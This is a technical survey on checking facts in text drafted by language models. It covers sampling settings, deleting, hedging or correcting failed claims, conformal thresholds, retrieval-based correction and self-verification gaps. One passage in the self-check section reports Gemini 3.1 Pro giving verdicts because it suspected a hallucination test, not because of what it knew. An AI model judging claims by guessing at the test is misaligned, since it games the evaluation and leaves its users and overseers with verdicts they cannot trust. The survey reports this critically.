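Under the stricter rule, the memory check deleted more false claims and fewer true ones than the search check. This is partly because the researchers built a test in which most claims were false and many described events that never happened, so a lack of information was a strong sign of falsehood. In a draft based on a reliable source, most claims would be true, and deleting everything that a memory check couldn't confirm would probably remove far more good text.

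GPT-4o also gave verdicts on 74 of the 114 claims for which the search returned nothing. Most of these verdicts were correct, probably because the model treated an empty result list as a sign that the claim was false. A verification pass shouldn't rely on such guesses. If a search returns nothing, software can assign "not found" without calling the model.

### Which models let the caller set the temperature

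Claude Fable 5.2 keeps its predecessors' restriction on temperature. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, developers should omit temperature, top-p and the related top-k setting, and some values return an error. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), the same settings can cause errors on Claude Haiku 5.5, a model for high-volume work that would otherwise be a natural choice for checking. A note from November 2026 indicates that the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepts them. AWS's *Request and Response* states that Claude Haiku 4.5 accepts either temperature or top-p, but not both in one request.

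OpenAI's GPT-5.4, like GPT-5.2, accepts a temperature only when its reasoning effort is "none". Developers may therefore have to choose between a checker that reasons and one with a fixed low temperature. Reasoning is probably more useful for a difficult verdict, such as the one on the flood. GPT-5 mini accepts only the default temperature of 1, according to an error message in *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum.

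TanStack's *Moving Sampling Options into modelOptions*, a guide to a programming library, includes sample code that sets the temperature to 0.3 for a preview version of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. It also covers sampling settings for Ollama, which runs open-weight models on the user's own computer. Open-weight models give the most control because the person running them chooses the decoding method.

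A successful request doesn't prove that the temperature setting took effect. *Opus 4.7 Breaking Changes, Bedrock GA & Vision Guide* (2026) states that Anthropic's own interface returns an error when developers set a non-default temperature for Claude Opus 4.7. But OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* states that OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models, ignores the setting for that model. A developer could request T = 0 there and unknowingly run the checker at the default temperature. The developer could test for this by sending a borderline claim, such as the one about the flood, twenty times with the same prompt and seeing whether the verdict or explanation changes more than rounding differences could explain.

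## Deleting, hedging or correcting a claim that fails

When a claim fails the check, the editor can delete it, hedge it or correct it. The choice depends mainly on what the evidence contains and how much harm an error would do.

### The three actions

Deletion removes the words that express the claim. It suits a detail that the text can spare, such as the name of the mayor in the note about the Harrow Bridge:

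> Opened in 1931, the 212-metre Harrow Bridge closed in 2019 after a flood.

Correction replaces the claim with one that the evidence supports. The editor can replace the flood with the reason that the source gives for the closure:

> Opened in 1931, the 212-metre Harrow Bridge closed for repairs in 2019.

Deleting "after a flood" without a replacement would leave "closed in 2019", which many readers would take to mean the bridge closed for good. The mayor's name can't be corrected, because the source doesn't name anyone. A model told to correct it anyway would have to rely on its memory or invent another name.

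Hedging keeps the claim but states it with less certainty, which suits a claim with partial support. Suppose the source also quoted an engineer who suspected that floodwater had weakened the bridge. The note could then read:

> Opened in 1931, the 212-metre Harrow Bridge closed for repairs in 2019, possibly because of flood damage.

Without that quotation, the same hedge would be misleading. So would this one:

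> Opened in 1931, possibly by Mayor Ellis, the 212-metre Harrow Bridge closed for repairs in 2019.

Adding "possibly" implies that someone had a reason to name Ellis, so the invented detail stays in the text and looks carefully considered. The hedge is also easily lost later, for example when another model summarises the note. An editor should hedge only when the evidence itself leaves the matter partly open.

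A less specific claim can sometimes replace a hedge. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) proposes this for long texts, where one overconfident detail often spoils an otherwise reasonable answer. If the source dated the opening only to "the early 1930s", the editor could change "in 1931" to match. Changing "Mayor Ellis" to "a local official" wouldn't work, because the source doesn't support the vaguer claim either.

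### When a claim is worth keeping

Some claims are hard to judge, and the checker may only be able to estimate how likely they are to be supported. Let p be that probability, v the value of a supported claim to the text, and c the cost of an unsupported one. If deleting the claim counts as zero, keeping it is worthwhile when:

p × v > (1 − p) × c

This is the same as requiring p > c / (v + c). If an error does as much harm as a supported claim does good, the threshold is 0.5. If it does nine times as much, the threshold is 0.9. Suppose p is 0.7 for the claim about flood damage and v is 1. When c is 1, keeping the claim is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average. When c is 9, keeping it is worth 0.7 − 2.7 = −2, so the editor should delete it. The lower value of c might suit notes that a developer uses to test search software, and the higher value might suit a plaque on the bridge.

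The same calculation can include hedging. For illustration, the next table uses half the value of an unhedged claim for a hedged claim that is supported, and a fifth of the penalty for one that is not.

| Cost of an error compared with the value of a claim | Delete | Hedge | Keep as written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | p below 0.29 | p from 0.29 to 0.62 | p above 0.62 |
| Nine times as high | p below 0.78 | p from 0.78 to 0.94 | p above 0.94 |

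In both rows, deleting is the best choice for a claim with p close to zero, so hedging the mayor's name is wrong. Hedging is sometimes the best choice only because the table assumes that it makes errors less harmful. If readers ignored the hedge, an error would do as much harm as an unhedged one, and a supported claim would still lose half its value.

The rule depends on an accurate estimate of p, and a model's stated confidence is a poor estimate. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a study in which models rated their confidence in their explanations at 94% on average, regardless of the explanations' quality. It is safer to have people label a sample of claims, then measure what share of those the checker scored at 0.9 are supported.

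### How readers interpret hedges

Readers disagree widely about what a hedge means. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people use and interpret "possible" to mean probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. They also take the same expression to mean a higher probability when it describes a common event or one with severe consequences. The same hedge could therefore suggest a higher probability for a catastrophic flood than for a minor one.

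A weak hedge can leave a claim fairly believable. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) includes examples that five people rated for certainty from 0 to 100. "If I recall correctly, it might have been 26 October 2021" averaged 55, while a plain statement about where two people first met averaged 78. These are single examples, but 55 would be far too high for a date with no support.

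One way to choose better hedges is to use data on how people interpret them. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) matches a model's confidence to particular phrases, using a meta-analysis of how people understood 35 common expressions. This gives the editor a consistent vocabulary, although it relies on average interpretations and individual readers differ. Letting a model choose its own wording is less reliable. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* cites work showing that models hedge little and inconsistently, and *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that their hedges don't reliably reflect how certain they are.

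In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested whether tone changes how carefully people read. Each of 800 participants saw a model's explanation of a moral judgement about an image and a short scenario. The researchers had added errors to many of the explanations and made the wording hedged (with words such as "might"), neutral or confident (with words such as "definitely"). Participants detected errors 50.4% of the time when the wording was hedged, 47.0% when it was neutral and 40.5% when it was confident. Their trust in the model barely changed, averaging 2.56, 2.70 and 2.70 out of 7.

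Confident wording therefore made people less critical, but hedging did little to lower their trust. The explanations were hedged throughout, so the experiment doesn't measure how people treat one hedged detail in a factual note. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that adding "possibly" to an invented mayor's name would protect readers. When it matters that the information is missing, a direct statement such as "the records consulted do not name who opened the bridge" is clearer, as long as it is true.

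### Setting a deletion threshold from labelled examples

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, developed a way to choose a deletion threshold that guarantees a chosen error rate. It applies conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses labelled examples to set limits on future errors. The procedure has five steps:

1. Generate texts for a set of sample prompts, split them into claims and have people label each claim correct or incorrect.
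2. Give each claim a score, with higher scores for claims that seem more likely to be correct.
3. For each text, find the lowest threshold at which deleting every claim below it leaves no incorrect claims, and at which no higher threshold lets one back in.
4. Choose an acceptable error rate, α. With n labelled texts, sort their thresholds from lowest to highest and take the one in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.
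5. In new texts, delete every claim that scores below this threshold, then merge the remaining claims into a single text.

Suppose a labelled text has three correct claims with scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3, and an incorrect one with a score of 0.6. Deleting the incorrect claim requires a threshold just above 0.6, which also deletes the correct claim at 0.3. With 50 labelled texts and an error rate of 20%, the final threshold is the 41st lowest of the 50. If a new text is of the same kind as the labelled ones, its own threshold is equally likely to fall in any of 51 positions among theirs. The final threshold therefore has at least a 41/51 chance, or about 80.4%, of being high enough for the new text.

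The guarantee applies to whole texts. At an error rate of 20%, about 800 of 1,000 edited texts should contain no incorrect claims, but the other 200 could contain any number of errors. An empty text also counts as correct. The guarantee holds for any scoring method, even random scores, because a poor method leads to a higher threshold and more deletion. A designer should therefore judge a checker by how much correct text survives at a given error rate.

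To score claims, Mohri and Hashimoto had GPT-4 write five more answers at a temperature of 1.0 and count how many contained each claim, much as in SelfCheckGPT. They labelled answers to 50 prompts from each of three datasets. For biographies, filtering raised the share of answers with no incorrect claims from about 25% to about 80%, but removed around half the claims. For questions people had typed into Google, it raised the share by about 15 percentage points and removed about a quarter of the claims. For mathematics solutions, it raised the share by a similar amount and removed only about a tenth of the claims.

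These results assume that the labelled and new texts are exchangeable (nothing distinguishes them systematically), that the labels are right, and that the merging step neither adds nor removes claims. GPT-4 does the merging and could do either. The guarantee is also an average over possible sets of labelled examples. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their 50 examples in half, the share of correct texts had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across splits. With only 25 labelled texts, the threshold could easily be noticeably too lenient.

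### What later tests of the guarantee found

*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on answers written from supplied reference texts, a setting closer to the two-pass procedure. At strict targets, the filter often deleted the entire answer. The guarantee also failed when the labelled examples came from a different model. With thresholds set on claims from GPT-4, the share of fully correct answers from a smaller model could fall below the target, most clearly in mathematics.

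Changing the drafting temperature could cause the same problem. A threshold set on drafts at T = 0.7 has no guarantee for drafts at T = 1.2, which may contain more invented claims, or more convincing ones. Chen and colleagues tested a similar change by replacing some correct claims with plausible false ones, and the share of correct answers fell sharply. Adding enough false claims to the labelled examples brought the share back to the target, but left many more answers empty. Anyone who changes the drafting model or its temperature should label a new sample.

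In the tests, checkers worked better when they gave numerical scores instead of yes-or-no answers. Averaging several responses also helped, but asking the model to reason step by step did not reliably improve results. Larger models were not consistently better at scoring. A small model trained to judge whether a text supports a claim did about as well as prompted language models. The paper's abstract reports an over 100-fold saving in computation, but the paper's estimates for one call of the same length imply a saving of about 29-fold for the small model compared with gpt-oss-20b.

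An average guarantee can also hold even when results for one type of text are poor. For example, notes about famous bridges might nearly all be correct while notes about obscure ones often contain errors. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) sets a separate threshold for each group to prevent this. Groups with few labelled examples get stricter thresholds and lose more text.

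Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, object to removing claims from finished text because the result can be incomplete or incoherent, and a model that repairs it may introduce new false claims. Their method accepts or rejects whole drafts. It scores each claim assuming the earlier ones are correct, multiplies the scores and accepts only drafts whose product exceeds a threshold. It can also give no answer. On biographies and mathematics problems, it produced more useful answers than removing claims did, with the same kind of guarantee.

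Discarding the whole draft when a claim fails could work well with a high-temperature draft pass, though it favours short drafts. It is most attractive for texts such as proofs, where deleting one step can make the rest useless, and less so for descriptive notes, which are usually still useful without one detail.

### Systems that correct with retrieved evidence

Many later systems that revise a finished text with retrieved evidence derive from RARR, which Gao and colleagues introduced in 2022. According to *RAC* (Li and Flanigan, 2025), RARR writes several questions about the text, searches the web for each one and revises the text after each search. The many searches make it slow, and a mistake in one revision carries over to the next.

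Li and Flanigan's system, Retrieval Augmented Correction, searches once and corrects once. It splits the text into atomic facts, compares each with the retrieved documents and labels it true, false or not mentioned. It corrects the false facts, keeps the others and then revises the text to match the corrected facts. For a biography of the South Korean actor Kang Ji-hwan, it changed the birth date from 12 March 1976 to 20 March 1977 and the debut year from 2003 to 2002.

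The researchers compared several systems on biographies written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, and ran the earlier systems themselves. EVER, another system in the comparison, corrects one sentence at a time with repeated searches. The scores are FActScores, and the last column shows each method's running time relative to writing the text from retrieved documents.

| Method | Drafts written from memory | Drafts written from retrieved documents | Running time |
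|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 78.9 | 93.4 | 1 |
| RARR | 79.6 | 85.5 | 70 |
| EVER | 93.3 | 93.7 | 98 |
| Retrieval Augmented Correction | 88.2 | 93.7 | 3.9 |

Correction helped most when the drafts were poor. Retrieval Augmented Correction raised Llama 2 7B's score from 48.7 to 79.8 when the model drafted without retrieval. When the drafts were written with retrieved documents, its gain of 0.3 points was too small to distinguish from chance, and RARR made the drafts clearly worse. An editor that changes sound text can do more harm than good when there are few errors to find.

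Li and Flanigan found the same pattern in their own system. For drafts written from memory, passing every fact to the correction step usually worked better than checking first, because the check missed some errors. Correcting everything introduced new errors into drafts written from documents, so for those it was better to correct only the facts that the check had labelled false. The two-pass procedure gives the writer a source, so it should also correct only the facts labelled false.

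They kept facts that the retrieved documents didn't mention, because deleting them gave worse results in preliminary experiments. Their aim was factuality, and a few retrieved pages can easily omit a true detail about an actor. But when the text has to be faithful to a given source, keeping such facts would leave unsupported details such as Mayor Ellis in the note.

One of the authors manually reviewed 100 answers by GPT-4o and judged that every stage had worked in 90. Retrieval caused the failure in four, and correction introduced a new error in one. These results are encouraging, but the questions were short and the drafts were already good.

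### Correction without outside evidence

*HalluClean* (Zhao and Zhang, 2026) has models correct text without searching for evidence. The model plans how to check the text, follows the plan, and decides whether the text contains a hallucination. If it does, the model rewrites the text using its own analysis. A separate model, GPT-4o-mini, checks the result.

The researchers measured how much the rewriting reduced the hallucinations that GPT-4o-mini detected (the reduction rate) and what share of rewrites were similar enough to a reference answer (the success rate). The threshold for the success rate was 0.85 on an automatic similarity score. With DeepSeek-V3 answering questions, the reduction rate was 74.0% but the success rate was only 37.5%. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rates were 72.5% and 25.5%.

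The gap suggests that a model can often remove a wrong answer without finding the right one. In this task it saw only the question and the answer, so any replacement had to come from memory. A text can therefore pass a second check after the editor replaces an error with a less obvious one, or with something too vague to be wrong.

The success rate is a rough measure. In an earlier version of the paper, Zhao and Zhang set the similarity threshold at 0.80, and the rate for DeepSeek-V3 was 64.5% instead of 37.5%. A correct answer in different words could fall below the threshold. But a wrong name in a long reply might hardly affect the similarity, which may partly explain the high success rate for dialogue (86.0%).

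### Edits to training documents

Even a true correction can be the wrong choice when the edited text will be used to train a model. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Model Factuality with Fine-grained Critique-based Evaluator*, trained a checker called FENCE and used it to revise a model's answers before training the model on them. Because earlier research had found that training a model on unfamiliar facts can make it hallucinate more, they first asked the model, without giving it any documents, whether each false claim was factual. If it answered "unknown", they removed the claim. Otherwise, they corrected it.

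One answer gave a wrong birth date for Ted Thompson, an American football executive. FENCE had evidence for the right date, but the revised answer omitted the date because the model had not learned it. In a biography for readers, inserting the right date would clearly have been better.

With this rule, the share of correct facts in biographies by Llama 3 8B rose from 50.96% to 65.41%. Correcting every error, whether or not the model had learned about the subject, raised it to 64.37%. The rule therefore added only about one point on 100 test prompts. Most of the gain came from the rest of the training method, which trained the model to favor answers that FENCE had scored highly.

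*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) examines deletion in training documents more directly. The researchers trained three models of about 7 billion parameters to write biographies, plot summaries and definitions of medical terms. Some training documents came from Wikipedia, and the models wrote the others themselves at a temperature of 0.7. The researchers split the documents into claims and compared three ways of deleting some of them:

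- a small checking model kept claims that the matching Wikipedia text supported;
- a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal states, kept claims that the model appeared to regard as true;
- a random filter kept claims without regard to their accuracy.

Another model merged the remaining claims into a document. If no claims remained, the output was a refusal such as "I'm sorry, I don't know much about" the subject. The researchers kept the number of claims equal across the main conditions, since shorter texts tend to be more accurate. The table shows the results for biographies by Mistral 7B.

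| Training documents | Supported claims | Claims per answer | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% |
| Wikipedia, shortened only | 54.9% | 10.1 | 26.9% |
| Wikipedia, filtered by the probe | 66.9% | 10.6 | 32.2% |
| Model-written, filtered at random | 53.4% | 12.5 | 28.5% |
| Model-written, filtered against Wikipedia | 69.5% | 11.2 | 27.6% |
| Model-written, filtered by the probe | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29.3% |

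Training on model-written documents filtered by the probe gave the highest share of supported claims for all three models on all three subjects, although in one case the lead was only 0.1 points. These documents contained more false claims than those filtered against Wikipedia. The researchers suggest that true but unfamiliar claims in the Wikipedia-filtered documents did more harm than familiar false ones in the probe-filtered documents, because the unfamiliar claims trained the model to make claims about things it hadn't learned.

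Much of the improvement came with a loss of detail. Random deletion alone raised the score from 29.6% to 53.4%, and the best method cut claims per answer from 63.1 to 10.5. Multiplying the average score by the average number of claims gives roughly 19 supported claims per answer before training and 8 afterwards. The researchers also trained the probe on verdicts from the Wikipedia check, so it wasn't independent of the documents.

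The best filter for training documents depends on what they are meant to teach. Deleting unfamiliar claims can be better than deleting false ones when the goal is to make a model more careful about what it already knows. When the goal is to teach new facts from a source, the editor should check against that source, since a filter based on what the model already knows could delete those facts.

### Damage caused by edits

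An edit can break the text around it. If the bridge note continued with "His speech drew a large crowd", deleting "by Mayor Ellis" would leave "his" with no referent. That sentence should also be deleted because it depends on the deleted claim, but a sentence that is still accurate may only need a name in place of the pronoun. An editor that works through failed claims one at a time can easily miss such problems, so it should reread the whole text after the last edit.

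Rewriting can also add claims. A model that tidies the note might write "Opened to the public in 1931" or "closed for major repairs", though the source supports neither addition. Rewriting may also lose facts, as probably happened in the final step of Chain-of-Verification. Software can limit the risk by applying simple deletions itself and sending a sentence to the model only when its grammar needs repair. It can then look for names and numbers that appear in the edited text but not in the source. This search would miss "major", so the checker should also judge any sentence the model rewrote.

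Omissions are harder to detect because every remaining claim may be true. In one of Mohri and Hashimoto's examples, GPT-4 listed four people called John Estes and said it couldn't tell which one the user meant. After filtering, only a short account of the blues guitarist Sleepy John Estes remained. The account is accurate, but the reader no longer learns that the name is ambiguous.

Park and colleagues found that models are much worse at detecting omissions than hallucinations. They tested 50 explanations for each type of error, running the check five times on each explanation. The check correctly identified contradictions every time and hallucinations 95.6% of the time, but omissions only 28.4% of the time. All five runs failed for more than half of the omissions. People also found omissions harder to detect, catching 39.4% of them and 66.3% of hallucinations in the main experiment.

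The omissions were missing steps in arguments about moral scenarios, so the figures can't be used to predict how often a checker would miss a harmful deletion in a factual note. The wording of the prompt also made a large difference. In a separate comparison, a general question about errors detected 31% of omissions, while a prompt that described the types of error detected 79%. Both raised false alarms on 20% of sound explanations. A prompt aimed at omissions detected 90%, but its false alarm rate was 50%.

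The software running a verification pass can keep a record of every deletion, which Park and colleagues' checkers lacked. It can show the checker the source, the deleted words and the edited sentence, and ask whether the sentence could now mislead a reader, rather than whether anything is missing. For example, a checker reviewing "closed in 2019" would also see "closed for repairs".

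## When a model can recognise its own errors

Checking a claim against a source is mainly a matter of reading. Checking it from memory is harder to justify, because the model has only the memory that produced the error. The argument that this can still work has three premises:

1. A model can have knowledge that it fails to use while writing.
2. A narrow question can bring that knowledge out.
3. Judging a proposed answer is easier than producing one, because there are only a few possible verdicts.

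### Knowledge that a model fails to use

Good evidence supports the first premise, even in recent models. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They checked whether a model had stored a fact by showing it the original passage up to the missing name or date and asking for the rest. They checked whether it could recall the fact by asking four questions without the passage, two in each direction. For example, a model might know which club hosted the first Oasis gig but fail to name the band when asked who played their first gig at that club.

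GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models stored 95% to 98% of the facts but could not recall 25% to 33% of them without extra reasoning. Part of this difference comes from the tests, because a model needed to pass only one of two storage tests but had to answer all four recall questions. Reasoning before answering let models recall 40% to 65% of the stored facts they could not recall directly.

Some stored knowledge is much harder to reach. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three small open-weight models, then trained a probe on each model's internal states to rank the answers. For 9% of the questions, the model never produced the right answer, but the probe ranked it above every wrong one when the researchers added it to the list.

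This result supports the first premise but not the second. The probe also ranked answers better than the model did when it was asked whether each answer was true. A checker that can only ask the model questions would therefore miss some of what the probe found.

### Narrow questions and the 70% figure

The best-known evidence for the second premise is a comparison in the Chain-of-Verification paper by Dhuliawala and colleagues. When Llama 65B listed people born in a given city, about 17% of the entries were correct, but it correctly answered about 70% of separate questions about those people.

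These figures measure different tasks, so they don't show that the model became four times as accurate. To write the list, the model has to find names that fit a city, whereas to answer a question such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?", it only has to supply the birthplace of a given person. A correct answer also counts towards the 70% when the list entry was wrong, as with "Chicago", which shows that Clinton should not have been on the New York list.

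Calderon and colleagues similarly found that models were worse at naming the subject of a fact than at supplying a detail about it, but the difference disappeared when the models could choose from several options. The models had the knowledge, but whether they could use it depended on the form of the question.

How much a checker with 70% accuracy helps an editor depends on how many errors the draft contains. For a rough calculation, suppose a list has 17 correct entries and 83 wrong ones, the model answers 70% of the questions about each group correctly, and software deletes every entry for which the model's answer about the birthplace doesn't match the city. About 12 correct entries and at most 25 wrong ones would remain, so at least 32% of the list would be correct. If the draft instead had 90 correct claims and 10 wrong ones, the same checker would delete 27 correct claims to remove at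 least 7 wrong ones, leaving 63 correct and at most 3 wrong.

### Defining the generation-verification gap

The generation-verification gap is the difference between how well a model judges answers and how well it produces them. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, give a definition for simple facts. Let G be the average probability that the model gives the right answer to a question. Let A be the share of right statements that it accepts, R the share of wrong statements that it rejects, and α the share of the statements shown to it that are wrong. Its verification score is:

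V = (1 − α) × A + α × R

The raw gap is V − G. This can be misleading, because a model that guesses at random scores 0.5 on yes-or-no questions but almost zero when it has to produce a name. Davidson and colleagues therefore also subtract the score that a model would get by always giving the more common verdict:

V′ = V − max(α, 1 − α)

Suppose a checker accepts 80% of correct statements and rejects 88% of wrong ones. If half the statements are wrong, V is 0.84 and V′ is 0.34. If only a tenth are wrong, V is about 0.81 and V′ is −0.09, so accepting everything would give more correct verdicts. The checker could still be worth using if missing an error is much worse than rejecting a correct statement, since V′ weights both mistakes equally.

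When a model checks its own answers, α is 1 − G, the share of its answers that are wrong. Davidson and colleagues define the self-checking gap as V − G with this value of α. The gap is zero for a model that accepts all its answers and 1 − 2G for one that rejects them all, which would be 0.66 if G were 0.17. A large gap can therefore come from indiscriminate rejection, so A and R need to be reported separately.

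### Teaching models invented facts

To study where the gap comes from, Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts in areas such as medicine and politics, so that no model could have already learned them. One was that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They wrote ten training sentences for each fact, all of them statements, and used these to train Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 models, each at two sizes between 3 and 14 billion parameters. They then tested whether each model could name the cure, confirm it when asked and reject a wrong pairing.

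All eight models learned to verify the facts before they could produce them. For a time, verification was well above chance while generation was close to zero. The gap narrowed as training continued, but it never closed in the smallest Phi-4 model. The training loss, the usual measure of progress, did not show when the gap opened or closed.

The researchers next trained the models on unrelated facts. The models' ability to produce the invented facts fell sharply, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher point. Larger models and those trained longer on the invented facts kept more of their ability to verify. A self-check could therefore catch errors about facts that a model once knew well but can no longer recall.

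In the last experiment, the researchers rewrote every training sentence about a fact to give a new answer, and the models soon produced only the new one. When asked to verify answers, however, the models confirmed both the new answer and the old one. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state. It probably happens because the new sentences never stated that the old answer was wrong. Most real updates don't either. For example, a news report about a new mayor rarely mentions that earlier articles naming the previous mayor are out of date.

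This affects how a checker should word its questions. "Is Ellis the mayor?" could get a "yes" years after Ellis left office, while "Who is the mayor?" would be more likely to get the current name. But if the model can recognise a fact and not recall it, the yes-or-no question could work where the open question fails. A checker could ask the open question first and, if the answer differs from the draft, show the model both answers and ask which is correct for the date in question. None of these experiments tested that combination.

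### The gap in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3

Davidson and colleagues could not control what commercial models had learned, so they used facts with different amounts of public coverage. They asked about closing prices of the S&P 500 share index, scores of NBA basketball games and winning numbers in the Mega Millions lottery from 2002 to 2024. They kept the wrong statements close to the truth, for instance by changing closing prices by up to 2% and basketball scores by up to 10 points.

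The results fell into three levels, depending on how much data covered a fact. With too little data, a model could neither produce nor verify the fact. With more, it could verify the fact but often not produce it. With enough, it could do both. Recent events usually reached the highest level, share prices reached it for earlier years than basketball scores did, and the lottery numbers never fully reached it. This may explain why earlier work found no gap between verifying and producing answers for Qwen-2 on common search questions, since a model may already be able to produce those answers.

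The table averages the three sets of facts, with the models at low reasoning effort.

| Model | Right answers produced | Right statements accepted | Wrong statements rejected | Verification score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 82% | 64% | 73% |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | 30% | 71% | 54% | 63% |
| GPT 5.4 Nano | 0% | 49% | 29% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 83% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
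| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 56% | 67% |

The raw gap is wider in the smaller models, but that doesn't make them better checkers. GPT 5.4 Nano has the widest gap, at 39 points, but it would have scored 50% on verification by guessing. It often, sensibly, declined to answer, but none of the models declined to give a verdict. A developer who uses a small model to save money should give it a source to read rather than rely on its memory.

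Moving from low to medium reasoning effort also left the share of right answers almost unchanged in every model. GPT 5.4 Mini accepted 91% of right statements, up from 71%, but rejected 43% of wrong ones, down from 54%. Calderon and colleagues found a large benefit from reasoning, but they compared it with no reasoning, and their facts came from Wikipedia articles. A model can infer a band's name from related facts more easily than it can infer an old basketball score.

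Some verdicts had little to do with memory. In one reply about lottery numbers, Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted a statement because, it reasoned, statements in such prompts usually match the data. In another, it rejected a statement because, it reasoned, such specific numbers were probably a test for hallucination. A checker that reasons like this could often be right in a test but much less often on a real draft.

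GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which come from different companies, both accepted the same wrong share price 3.3 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Some of this overlap may be due to wrong prices that were very close to the right ones.

The researchers looked for a multi-verse state in these models using the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of popular songs. Models were less likely to reject a song that had held the same position in a nearby week than a random song from the top ten. The effect was strongest for songs from one week away. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with invented facts, because both songs did hold the position in their own weeks and the model may only have confused the dates.

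### When a self-check helps

The three levels of coverage suggest when checking from memory is worthwhile. Let g be the share of a draft's claims that are right. If software deletes every claim the model rejects, the right claims that remain are g × A of the original total, and the wrong ones are (1 − g) × (1 − R). The middle row of the next table uses GPT 5.4's results for basketball games from around 2013, when it got 50% of scores right, accepted 80% of right scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones. The other rows use invented figures. For little coverage, g is 0.10 and the model guesses. For high coverage, g is 0.95, A is 0.98 and R is 0.80.

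| Coverage of the facts | Right claims per 100, before and after | Wrong claims per 100, before and after | Share right, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little to recognise them | 10, then 5 | 90, then 45 | 10%, then 10% |
| Enough to recognise but often not recall them | 50, then 40 | 50, then 6 | 50%, then 87% |
| Enough to recall them | 95, then 93 | 5, then 1 | 95%, then 99% |

The check helps most at intermediate coverage. With too little coverage, it deletes half the text at random and the remainder is no more reliable, while with high coverage it works but there are few errors left to remove. The 87% is probably optimistic for a self-check, because the researchers wrote the wrong scores that GPT 5.4 rejected, and a model may be more likely to accept its own errors.

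The name of the mayor who opened a small-town bridge in 1931 probably belongs in the top row, and Juncker's first name in the bottom row. Most other facts are hard to place because developers rarely know what a model saw in training. They can test by taking known facts of the same kind, altering half of them and asking the model whether each one is true. If the model does little better than chance, its memory is no use for checking claims of that kind.

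Giving the model a source largely avoids the problem. The survey *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and revises its own answer, depends on the model's memory just as Chain-of-Verification does. It also cites tests on reasoning tasks in which models that tried again without outside feedback kept old errors or added new ones. In the two-pass procedure, it is therefore best to check a claim against the model's memory only when the source doesn't settle it and the text needs to be factual rather than strictly faithful to that source.

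### Step-by-step checking in an older model

*Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida, 2025) tested whether step-by-step reasoning helps a model find false sentences that it wrote. GPT-3.5 Turbo paraphrased 26,803 true sentences and then made a false version of each by changing one key phrase, such as "Scotland" to "Ireland". It detected 21.9% of the false sentences when asked for an immediate yes or no, and 58.2% when it first reasoned through each part of the sentence.

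The paper's precision figures imply that the reasoning also made the model wrongly flag more true sentences, up from about 4% of them to 11%. Overall accuracy still improved, from 59.0% to 73.5%.

GPT-3.5 Turbo is an old model, and its scores are a poor guide to how current models perform. The differences between topics are more useful because they fit the argument about coverage. With reasoning, the model caught more than 80% of false sentences on some topics in geography and business, but under 40% on some topics about people and entertainment. Detection also rose with the number of views the relevant Wikipedia pages received.

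However, the experiment does not fully support the paper's title. The model wrote the false sentences on request, whereas it would state a real hallucination as fact. To test how similar the two were, the researchers hid the changed phrase and had the model fill the gap. It chose the same false phrase 3.17% of the time, compared with 0.775% by chance. This rate is still low enough to suggest that most of the false sentences were not ones the model would have written unprompted.

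### Training a model to check itself

VeriFY, the training method in *Do I Really Know?*, teaches a model to decline to answer when its answer changes after a verification question. A larger model writes those questions for the training examples. In one example, the model first names Eisenhower as the president when the first Peanuts cartoon appeared. When the question is reworded, it names Truman, detects the conflict and declines to answer. Truman was correct, so the method avoided an error but also discarded the right answer.

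The next table shows the results for Gemma-2-9B, trained only on questions from TriviaQA. Recall lost is the share of questions the model could answer but now declines.

| Test | Right answers, before and after | Wrong answers, before and after | Recall lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 77.0%, then 74.3% | 22.0%, then 9.7% | 6.1% |
| Natural Questions | 49.7%, then 43.7% | 43.2%, then 24.3% | 13.1% |
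| HotpotQA | 37.0%, then 30.2% | 46.7%, then 23.7% | 19.3% |

The trained model gave far fewer wrong answers on every test. It avoided between four and five errors for each right answer lost on TriviaQA, and a little over three on the other two. Training also led the model to correctly answer some questions it had previously got wrong, so right answers fell by less than the lost recall might suggest.

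The paper's abstract reports a reduction in recall of 0.4% to 5.7%, but its detailed tables show larger losses. Across all eight models, recall for the versions that skipped hallucinated content fell by about 6% to 15% on TriviaQA and by 17% to 33% on HotpotQA, whose questions often require combining several facts. Developers can expect the larger losses when the questions differ from those in training.

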